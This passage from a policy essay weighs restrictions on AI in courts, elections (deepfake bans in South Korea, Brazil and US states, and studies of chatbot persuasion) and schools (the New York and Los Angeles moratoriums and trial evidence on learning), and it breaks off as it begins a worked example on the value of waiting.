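A single AI system could remove much of this variation, but it would also spread its own mistakes more widely. A judge who misunderstands the law harms the people in her courtroom, while a program with the same misunderstanding, used by every court in a country, harms everyone with that kind of case. There may also be no conflicting rulings to alert an appeals court. Courts could get some of the benefit while leaving decisions to humans, for example by using software to find judges whose results differ sharply from their colleagues'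 and having other judges review those cases.

Delay is the more serious objection in India. A tenant who waits ten years to recover a deposit has hardly received justice, even if the judge listens carefully at the end. Using AI to assist judges can shorten the wait, but reserving the decision for them limits how much. Suppose a judge spends ten hours on a case, including six on reading, research and drafting. If AI halves those six hours, the case takes seven hours and she can finish 43 percent more cases in the same time. If checking the AI's work takes another hour and a half, the gain falls to about 18 percent.

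For small money claims, a country with such a backlog could reasonably go further and let both sides agree to have an AI decide within a week, with the right to a human hearing if either rejected the result. The court would have to keep that hearing reasonably quick, because people facing a ten-year wait for a judge would have little real choice but to accept the AI's decision. It would also need to publish how often people rejected the AI's decisions and how often judges then changed them.

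Offering a faster AI verdict would be much harder to justify in a criminal case. A defendant in jail might accept just to get out sooner, as some innocent people already plead guilty to go home. More judges, earlier bail hearings and faster translation would shorten her wait without requiring her to give up a human judge.

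## Elections

Courts rarely order a new election when a lie has deceived some voters, so lawmakers who worry about AI in elections try to act before the vote. Because the election date is fixed, they can declare a blackout period, which bans a certain use of AI for a set time and then ends automatically.

AI could affect at least four parts of an election, and they need different rules:

- Officials register voters, check ballots and count them.
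- Campaigns and their supporters publish ads, videos and posts.
- Chatbots hold personal conversations with voters to win them over.
- Voters ask AI about candidates, issues and how to vote.

### Counting and checking ballots

Vote counting needs little protection from AI if voters mark paper ballots. The count has a right answer, and people can check the software by recounting a sample of ballots by hand. They could not do this without paper, so using paper ballots matters more than what kind of software counts them.

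Other election work requires judgment. In parts of the United States, software compares the signature on a mail ballot's envelope with the one on file. If it wrongly rejects a ballot, a citizen loses her vote and may not find out until after the election. Software that picks names to remove from the voter roll can do the same harm.

Reserving certain decisions for officials would suit both tasks. Software could approve ballots, but only an official could reject one, and only after giving the voter a chance to respond. If the software flagged 2,000 of a county's 100,000 mail ballots and staff spent two minutes on each, the checks would take about 67 hours of staff time, which a small team could finish in a few days.

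### South Korea's 90-day ban

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI. South Korea's National Assembly passed a ban on campaign deepfakes in December 2023. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may produce, edit or distribute realistic AI-generated campaign material, according to Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes*. At other times, the material must carry a label. The ban applies even to material that deceives nobody, so a labeled recording of AI reading a candidate's platform in her own voice, made at her request, would be illegal during those 90 days.

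The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $34,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* gives a lower maximum of five years or 30 million won for manipulating videos to help elect or defeat a candidate.

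South Korean officials have found many more illegal election deepfakes than they have punished. The election commission identified 129 in less than three weeks in early 2024, according to The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported the first penalties only in December 2025, after officials in a small city fined two people 5 million won each, a tenth of the maximum.

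South Korea increased enforcement against election misinformation before its local elections of June 3, 2026. The OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) describes the first candidate reported to the police over a deepfake video. In April, prosecutors assigned 600 investigators to fake news and smear campaigns, according to the OECD's *South Korean Prosecution Mobilizes Against AI-Generated Election Misinformation* (2026). Officials told Daum that manipulated material was still spreading quickly, often in closed online groups.

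### Brazil's rules for 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes campaign rules and judges disputes. Throughout the campaign, it bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown consents. The ban covers fake audio and video of living, dead and fictional people, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). The court had already issued the ban when an AI-generated version of former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, appeared at his party's national convention on July 25, 2026.

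*Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court unanimously approved additional rules for that October's general elections. The full text, *Resolução nº 23.755* (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026), includes a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. During that time nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labelled. Judge Dias Toffoli calls this "technological silence" in *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, 2026).

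The reason for a blackout is that false claims take time to correct. If a fake confession appears three weeks before the vote, the candidate can deny it and reporters can investigate, but if it appears the night before, many people will vote before they hear the denial. The extra 24 hours make it harder to spread fake evidence of fraud while officials are announcing the results.

Platforms must remove illegal content at once, and candidates who use deepfakes can lose their registration or their seat. If manipulation is too hard to prove, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the publisher, who must then show how AI was used and that the information is true. This helps a victim who cannot afford a forensic expert, but it could hurt someone who filmed a real scandal on a phone and cannot prove that the video is genuine.

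The rules on campaign advertising do not apply to messages that individuals send privately or in restricted groups with the recipients' consent. This protects private conversation but leaves open the same route that worries Korean officials.

### American deepfake laws in court

According to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, the United States has no federal rules on AI in elections, and there is no consensus among state laws. Several of these state laws have failed in court because the First Amendment protects political speech, including much false speech.

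The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a video, labeled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced the video and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

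One law, AB 2839, banned realistic fakes that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if the fakes were likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Satire was legal only with a label. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled the law unconstitutional in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must be the least restrictive way to achieve its purpose, and he found several reasons why this one was not:

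- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.
- Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it had not harmed them.
- Nobody could reliably predict what would harm a candidate's prospects. The state's own lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal.
- The label on satire would often have filled the whole screen, and would "kill the joke".

Mendez also struck down the other law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates when users reported them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

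Other judges have reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026).

A Montana law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A political group altered photos of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state opened an investigation (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*). In September 2026, seven weeks before the midterms, a judge barred the state from enforcing the law against the group, allowing it to run its planned ads (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

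Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force, mainly for procedural reasons. Under the law, it is a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. An appeals court refused to suspend the law because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The social network X lost part of its own challenge because it could not show that the law had harmed it, according to FindLaw. Neither decision settled whether the law violates the First Amendment.

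| Place | What the rule covers | Penalty | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Realistic AI campaign material, for 90 days before the vote | Prison or a fine | 129 deepfakes found in early 2024; first fines reported in December 2025 |
| Brazil | Campaign deepfakes at any time, and new AI likenesses around voting day | Removal; candidates may lose their seat | An AI Bolsonaro appeared at a party convention |
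| Minnesota | Deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or sway a vote, for 90 days | Criminal penalties | In force; speech question undecided |
| California | Deceptive fakes likely to hurt a candidate | Lawsuits for damages | Judge barred enforcement against the plaintiffs; appeal filed |
| Montana | Negative AI ads without a disclaimer | State enforcement after a complaint | Judge barred enforcement against one group |
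| Hawaii | Recklessly distributed deceptive media | Not enforceable after the ruling | Struck down |

Defenders of these laws reply that corrections come too late. California's expert told Mendez that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too quickly for governments to counter. The other side's expert pointed to crowdsourced fact-checks on social networks, and Mendez held that the state had not shown such methods would fail. But fact-checks help much less on the last night of a campaign, which is the best argument for a short blackout.

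American courts would probably strike down a blackout. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on election-day editorials that urged people to vote a particular way. Alabama wanted to protect voters from last-minute accusations, but the Court pointed out that people could still make accusations the day before, and the law would then stop newspapers from answering them. Brazil's blackout also allows accusations just before it begins, but candidates can still reply in person or in an ordinary video.

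A narrower law has better prospects. Mendez suggested limiting the ban to false speech that causes a legal harm such as voter intimidation, or to provable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting. One of California's examples was a 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. A law against false voting instructions would protect people from calls like that without banning the Harris parody.

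### How well chatbots persuade

Laws on deepfakes do not cover a chatbot that openly argues for a candidate. In December 2025, two large studies in *Nature* and *Science* measured how well such chatbots persuade people.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The experiments involved about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. A pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. The effects were larger than those usually found for video ads. Conversations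 lasted three to five rounds, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the paper.

In their *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on political issues instead of candidates. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

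| What the researchers measured | Effect on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation | 9.4 points |
| Most persuasive combination of methods | 15.9 points |
| The same, among people who disagreed at first | 26.5 points |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points more |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 points more |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points more |
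| Giving the AI personal information about the user | 0.4 points more |

A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, was still there.

These results suggest that some popular rules would not work as intended. Banning the use of personal data would barely make chatbots less persuasive. Restricting only the largest models would not be enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. They did this by having a second program choose the most promising of at least 12 replies each time.

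A ban on lies would also leave most of the effect, because persuasiveness seemed to depend on the number of claims, true or false. The most persuasive setups did make more false claims (about 30 percent, compared with an average of 16 percent), but telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The false claims still matter, since voters may believe them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) also point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

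*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior as well as attitudes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than expert humans with strong incentives to win, including elite debaters. The researchers warn that the outcome of a contest could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI.

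### Why a campaign differs from an experiment

Researchers can ensure that participants talk with a chatbot, but a campaign can't ensure that voters will. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that many people would choose to have a long, demanding political discussion with a chatbot. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in real politics. Voters also hear from the other side, and the effects of persuasion in September may fade by November.

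A campaign chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. If 2 percent of voters talk to the chatbot and each moves 4 points toward its candidate, the average movement across all voters is 0.08 points, or less than 0.03 points if two thirds of the effect fades. Either shift would matter only in an extremely close race.

A bias in the assistants people already use could have a much larger effect. In the AP-NORC survey before the November 2026 US midterms, 21 percent of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If their assistants all moved them 4 points in the same direction, the average shift across all adults would be 0.84 points, about ten times as much. This is only an illustration, because someone who asks for a list of candidates is not having a debate, and different assistants may lean in different directions.

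### What voters ask chatbots

A chatbot can also mislead voters without favoring anyone. If it gives the wrong registration deadline, someone who trusts it could lose her vote. Other people will catch the mistake because they see a reminder in the mail or check with a neighbor. The AP-NORC survey shows how many Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about their choices, but not how often the answers were wrong or whether they changed the result of a race.

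Brazil bars companies that offer AI systems from letting them rank or recommend candidates, express a preference or advise anyone how to vote, even when the user asks. This would stop a popular assistant from quietly favoring one party, but it could also make companies so cautious that their chatbots refuse to compare candidates' positions, which is what an undecided voter most needs. The EU allows apps that match voters with parties but treats them as high-risk.

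Access to this information matters most in small races. A voter who can't use AI can still read hundreds of news stories about a presidential race, but may have only yard signs to go on when choosing a member of the county water board. *How AI Will Change Democracy*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, suggests that AI could explain local elections that aren't important enough to attract journalists. Villaplana and Malý (2026), in *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*, make a similar point about primaries, where candidates often belong to the same party and voters lack trustworthy ways to compare them. They have built a free set of prompts for gathering public information about the candidates.

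### Candidates with little money

A ban on AI may also protect candidates who are already well known. A rich campaign can hire writers, translators and a film crew, while a newcomer may have to use AI or go without. Schneier expects AI to help campaigns talk to voters, raise money and run polls in elections of every size.

When the engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, he used an AI version of himself to answer voters' questions. He came fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, according to *Synthetic political actors*. His party, Team Mirai, won one seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026. But AI was only part of his appeal, and it hasn't helped every candidate. AI Steve, a candidacy centered on a chatbot, came last with 179 votes.

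One reply is that AI could just as easily widen the gap. If the best systems persuade better than expert humans, wealthy campaigns will buy more of them and pay to show them to more voters. Hackenburg and colleagues' success with a small model suggests that the technology may stay affordable, but reaching voters will still cost money.

A better reply is that a rule can allow cheap, honest uses. A ban on fake videos of opponents does not stop a newcomer from using AI to translate her leaflets or draft a speech. Brazil's ban goes further than fairness requires, because it also stops a candidate from using an AI version of herself in a video she can't afford to film. California exempted candidates who made labeled fakes of themselves, but Mendez counted that exemption against the law because it gave candidates a freedom that other speakers did not have. In the United States, making a deepfake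 law fairer to poor candidates can therefore make it harder to defend in court.

### What can be shielded without keeping voters uninformed

Election administration is the easiest part to shield, because allowing only human officials to reject ballots or remove voters from the rolls takes no information away from anyone.

Campaign material can be shielded from AI only in narrow ways. Banning deliberate falsehoods about how to vote, such as a fake announcement that the polls close at noon, deprives voters of nothing useful. A three-day blackout on AI likenesses deprives them of little, because candidates can still speak for themselves, and it makes sense in countries whose constitutions allow it. Wider bans take away satire and the cheapest honest way for some candidates to reach people.

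Rules for persuasive chatbots could sensibly depend on who starts the conversation. A voter who opens a campaign's chatbot to ask about its housing policy wants the information, and a label that names the campaign is enough. A program that contacts a million people uninvited could be banned without stopping anyone from looking for answers. American law already requires consent for most robocalls to cell phones, including political ones, and the Supreme Court kept that restriction in 2020. A similar rule for chatbots would have a better chance in court than a law that depends on whether each message is deceptive.

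Elections should not be shielded from voters' own use of AI. AI often helps voters most in races with no other coverage, and a ban would leave them with less information. An ordinary safety rule should address wrong answers about dates and polling places, for example by requiring chatbots to take this information from the election office and link to its website.

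## Schools

Los Angeles and New York, the two largest school districts in the United States, have each barred AI from their classrooms twice. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, weeks after its release, and New York did so in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. But by May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" the chatbot, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Both districts had acted without waiting for evidence about learning, and little existed at the time.

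The Los Angeles school district launched its own AI assistant in 2024 and then shut it down (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*). Until this year, the district let students aged 13 and over use AI under supervision after they completed a lesson on "digital citizenship".

In New York, the second ban grew out of a failed attempt to write permissive rules. In March 2026 the city published draft guidance that sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green. Nearly all student use was yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Teachers objected that a child might go from a class that allowed every chatbot to one with stricter rules.

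Parents were already organizing before Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office, when Haimson started the petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. In April, protesters took it to City Hall with more than 2,200 signatures, according to Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. They went to the mayor because he controls the city's schools and could overrule his chancellor. By June the chancellor, Kamar Samuels, had conceded that the draft "missed the mark", and in July the city paused software purchases. On September 2 the parents got a one-year moratorium instead of the two years they had requested. Mamdani said that this gave the city time to evaluate the policy, and that he would extend it if the results justified doing so, according to the NYC Mayor's Office.

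Los Angeles announced its own one-year pause the same day, surprising its school board. The board had voted unanimously in June to limit screen time but had left AI to a new committee. Blume (2026) reports in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators then blocked generative AI on their own authority. Parents who came to the committee's first meeting to demand a moratorium learned there that one was already in place. Board member Nick Melvoin did not object to the pause but expressed "some discomfort" that the board had never authorized it.

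New York's pause at least followed months of public debate, whereas elected officials in Los Angeles found out about the decision there afterward. The parents at the Wednesday committee meeting were delighted, but a group of activists can't consent on behalf of the families of 378,000 students.

Most American districts have not gone this far. About 35 states have issued guidance, which mostly leaves the choice to teachers. Katy, near Houston, restricts generative AI through sixth grade, and Haddonfield, New Jersey, bars it through second. Houston, by contrast, has nine campuses meant to prepare students for an "AI-enabled world" and plans up to 100 by 2031, according to Tech Policy Press. In Chicago, school board candidates were signing a pledge in September to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

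On December 2, Jeff Freitas, the president of the California Federation of Teachers, called for a statewide moratorium on AI in classrooms in CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026). He wants Governor Gavin Newsom to impose it by executive order until the legislature passes a law that gives educators a say, trains them, protects privacy and forbids replacing them with AI. None of these conditions depends on whether AI helps students learn, so the moratorium could end before that is known or continue despite good evidence for an AI tutor. The ban on replacing teachers may be wise, but it also protects the union's members.

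### What the two pauses leave open

| | New York | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, through eighth grade | About 378,000, in all grades |
| High school | Five pilots for up to 50,000 students, plus career programs | Blocked on district devices |
| Teachers | May use AI for planning, but not for grading | May use AI on district devices |
| AI at home | No limit on personal devices | No limit, unless the student logs in to a district account |
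| Next step | A coalition's report in April 2027 | A committee's recommendations by the end of the school year |

New York's high school pilots are small, with a maximum of 45 minutes a week, according to the mayor's office. In one, students spend 10 to 15 minutes a week using Quill, a program that helps them find evidence in a text. In another, they get step-by-step math coaching for 20 minutes. None of the five programs is a general chatbot. The city also bans companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, in every grade. Students with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need.

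Los Angeles enforces its pause mainly with Lightspeed, a web filter that sorts websites and apps into categories. The district blocks everything in the AI category on its laptops. The block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. A student who isn't signed in can still do her homework with a chatbot on her own phone.

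This method works well for a website that only offers a chatbot, but badly when AI is one feature of something a school needs, such as a search engine or a design program. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, but Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that students can hardly avoid reading them. Education Week (2026) reported in July that schools could not disable Google's AI Mode, which answered every homework question from testers posing as children. By the autumn, Google was planning to give schools an on/off switch for AI.

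Suppliers' default settings can also make schools' decisions easier or harder. When Google added its Gemini AI to Classroom, a platform with more than 150 million users, the new tab appeared without the vetting that schools usually do first, according to Education Week (2026). It stayed off in districts that had already switched Gemini off for students, which gave them time to review the feature, while more permissive districts had to review it after it appeared.

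Both districts will probably make longer-term decisions in 2027. The Los Angeles committee next meets on December 9 and has meetings scheduled until April 7. In New York, the coalition of parents, teachers and experts is due to report in April, but the city is still developing what New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* calls a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Any high school can apply to join, so the pilots will probably attract schools that already favor using AI. The activists who won the pause complain that the city has no metrics for judging the tools. They would resist a return to looser rules, which makes a quiet reversal like the one in 2023 less likely.

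### Guided use in Estonia, age limits in China

Estonia chose to bring AI into its schools under guidance. Its AI Leap program, which the government runs with private partners, began in September 2025 with a plan to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 free access to AI and to train 3,000 teachers. Officials reasoned that most teenagers already used chatbots and should learn to use them well.

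Estonia and New York both let teenagers use AI at school, and neither program gives chatbots to eight-year-olds, so the two are more alike than they look. They differ mainly in how many teenagers they include and what those teenagers can use. Estonia planned for two whole year groups to use chatbots, while New York limits its pilots to about 5 percent of its students and doesn't allow chatbots in them.

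Guidelines issued by China's education ministry in May 2025 set different rules for each stage of school. Primary school students may not use open-ended generative AI on their own, though teachers may use it in class. Middle school students may examine how such systems produce their answers, and high school students may use them for research projects. China also requires lessons about AI, and Beijing's schools must provide at least eight hours a year, starting with six-year-olds.

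An age limit doesn't need an end date, because every child outgrows it, but it also doesn't force anyone to check whether the ages are right. China can restrict AI use at home, which no American school district can do. During the national college entrance exam in June 2025, several of the country's largest AI companies switched off their chatbots' ability to read photographs, to prevent students from getting answers by photographing the questions. The shutdown applied to everyone in the country for a few days, including people who used the feature for purposes unrelated to the exam.

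### AI that explains and AI that does the work

A student can ask a chatbot to explain why her equation is wrong or to give her the answer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. About 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, and the rest had no AI. Then everyone took an exam without AI.

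| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The safeguards prevented the harm, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students who had practiced without AI.

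A trial in Nigeria had a more encouraging result. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank describe a six-week after-school program in which secondary school students worked on English with a GPT-4 chatbot twice a week, guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group had no after-school program, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot and how much from up to 18 extra hours of supervised English.

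AI can also help teachers. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a human tutor might say next during an online math session, so the student still talks to a person and does her own thinking. In a two-month trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American students from schools with many poor families, it raised the share of students who mastered a topic by 4 to 14 percentage points. The least experienced and lowest-rated tutors improved the most.

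These are a few of the better studies in a weak field. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, in a review that Stanford published in November 2026, found only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among 1,686 papers, or about 3 percent. Most of the new ones involved university students. The review concludes that AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when it produces their work, but that neither use helps consistently. Some of its evidence from schools bears directly on the American pauses:

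| Students | What they or their teachers used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,997 in US grades 6 to 8 | An AI tutor added to math software | Fewer questions completed, and no overall gain on a later test |
| 1,423 in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons, for eight weeks | Scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
| 2,045 US sixth graders (not randomized) | AI questions and feedback in reading and writing lessons | About 8 points higher on a state test |
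| 344 aged 14 and 15 in England | A chatbot for studying two texts | Less learning than from taking notes |
| 2,816 in grades 5 to 12 in Turkey | A chatbot for their teachers | Less motivation, and no change in average exam scores |

Mamdani's remark that he had seen no independent study showing benefits for younger students holds up fairly well. The largest randomized trial in American middle schools found no overall gain, and the trial in Sierra Leone was not independent because Google helped run it. The study of sixth graders is more favorable, but it lacked random assignment, so the schools that used the software may have differed in other ways.

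The evidence that AI harms younger children is just as thin. None of the studies of student tools in the Stanford review included children below fifth grade. No trial has measured whether chatbots help or harm six-year-olds, so New York's case for keeping chatbots away from them depends on caution and on what people think early childhood is for.

The distinction between explaining and doing the work is also less reliable than it sounds, so a district can't assume that a product works because its supplier calls it a tutor. In one experiment, 199 American college students learned more when a chatbot gave them the answer and an explanation at once than when it made them work through hints first, the opposite of what the Turkish results would suggest. In another experiment, with 211 undergraduates, those who studied a topic with AI still knew more about it a week later than those who used traditional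 resources. The gains lasted better among students who had mostly asked for explanations, but the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked may have been more curious to begin with.

Students' opinions are also a poor guide to how much they learn. The English teenagers preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more, although they learned the least from it. If New York relied on student feedback from its pilots, it could easily approve a program that students enjoy but learn little from.

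Two findings concern uses of AI that the pauses permit, and the first is about homework. Researchers analyzed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an American math program, from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared problems that students can paste into a chatbot with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students began to rush through the pasteable problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that much of the damage may happen on students' own phones, in places a classroom ban doesn't cover.

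The second is teachers' use of AI. In the Turkish trial listed in the table, teachers mostly had the chatbot produce materials and accepted them with few changes. Students' motivation and confidence fell, although nobody had told them about the AI, and exam scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. In an English trial, teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide saved 25 minutes a week on preparing lessons, with no detected loss of quality. New York and Los Angeles have good reason to let teachers keep using AI, but they should check how it affects lessons.

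### Whether a pause hurts poorer students

Parents with time and money can choose a good AI tutor, sit with their child and make sure the tutor doesn't write the child's essays. Other children will have a free chatbot and no supervision, or no AI at all. Marcinek (2026), in *We Can Limit AI Without Leaving Kids Unprepared*, supports much of New York's policy but worries that schools will quietly hand the job of preparing children for AI to "families with very different capacities to do it". School districts differ in similar ways. The computer scientist David Touretzky told Axios in 2025 that schools already under stress want to ban ChatGPT because they don't know how to cope with it. Richer districts can experiment, according to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025).

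Supporters of shielding schools reply that it hurts poorer students only if the AI tools would have helped them. Knox (2026), in *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, thinks many of the tools would harm them. She wants to bar districts from buying any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children until it passes a bias test designed around the students whom digital tools have harmed before. Sandra Martinez Roe, a Los Angeles parent, would rather spend the money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants.

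The evidence on which students gain most from AI is mixed. In Sierra Leone, the students who were already good at math gained the most. In a European study of beginners learning to program, unrestricted chatbot access left students who knew little at the start further behind. But an AI system in Taiwan that chose the order of practice problems helped beginners and students at lower-ranked schools most, and Tutor CoPilot worked in schools that serve poor families. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI narrows or widens inequality in education.

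The harm from delaying AI in schools depends largely on what students miss. Learning to use a chatbot a year late is a small loss, because students can catch up quickly. A year without an AI tutor would matter far more if the tutor could do for free what richer families pay a human tutor to do. It would also matter far more for a struggling reader who falls further behind each month.

New York could keep its pause and still answer part of Marcinek's criticism by teaching younger students about AI. It requires high school students to take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong, but Hidalgo notes that the announcement described none for younger students. A twelve-year-old who uses a chatbot at home every night would therefore get no such lessons at school. Schools can teach children about AI before letting them use it freely, as Beijing's do.

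### A trial for the rest of the year

New York still has time to settle one useful question before next September: does AI feedback help seventh graders learn to write, or does it only improve the essays they write with it? The city would need to exempt a few schools from the pause and ask parents for permission. It could then assign 120 willing schools at random to three groups of 40:

1. Students have their usual lessons.
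2. Students spend 30 minutes a week revising their own drafts with an AI program that comments on them but won't write any text.
3. Students spend the same 30 minutes revising their drafts with comments from classmates and the teacher.

The third group avoids the problem with the Nigerian trial. If the second group improved more than the first but no more than the third, the extra practice would explain the gain, and schools could get the same gain without AI. The city should assign whole schools to groups, because students would share the program with friends at the same school.

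The main outcome should be the score on an essay that students write by hand, with no devices in the room, and that graders mark without knowing which group the student was in. Every student would write one essay in January, before the program starts in February, a second in June, and a third in October to test whether any gain lasts through the summer. Surveys could cover motivation, but the result shouldn't depend on them.

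With about 100 seventh graders in each school, the trial would involve 12,000 students. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between two groups. This assumes that 15 percent of the variation in scores lies between schools, and that the January essays predict 70 percent of the variation between schools and half of the variation within them. With only 20 schools in each group, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 or more. A trial of that size could find an effect as large as the one in Sierra Leone, but it might miss a smaller one that still mattered. Only the 4,000 students in the second group would use AI, which is less than 1 percent of the students under the pause.

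The June results could be ready in August, after the coalition's report in April but before schools reopen. The coalition could use its report to commit the city in advance to how it will act on the results. For example, the city could allow the program in seventh and eighth grade if its users wrote better than the third group, including in the poorest schools, and keep it out if they wrote worse. If there was no clear difference, parents and teachers would have to decide whether the program was worth its cost, knowing that students were not missing much without it.

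Five months is too short to show what years of AI feedback would do, and seventh graders already know how to write a paragraph. The city would have no basis for assuming that a good result would hold for third graders, who are still learning how. It could let older students use AI feedback and keep the pause for younger ones.

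## What waiting costs and who pays

If New York ran that trial, most of its seventh graders would go without the writing program for at least another year, even if the program turned out to work well. Anyone who defends the pause has to weigh those students' loss against what the city would learn from the trial.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows how to value waiting in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that builds cannot get the wilderness back, but one that waits can still build later, when it knows more about what the land is worth. The advantage of keeping that choice open is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and people will have a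 chance to learn more.

### A worked example

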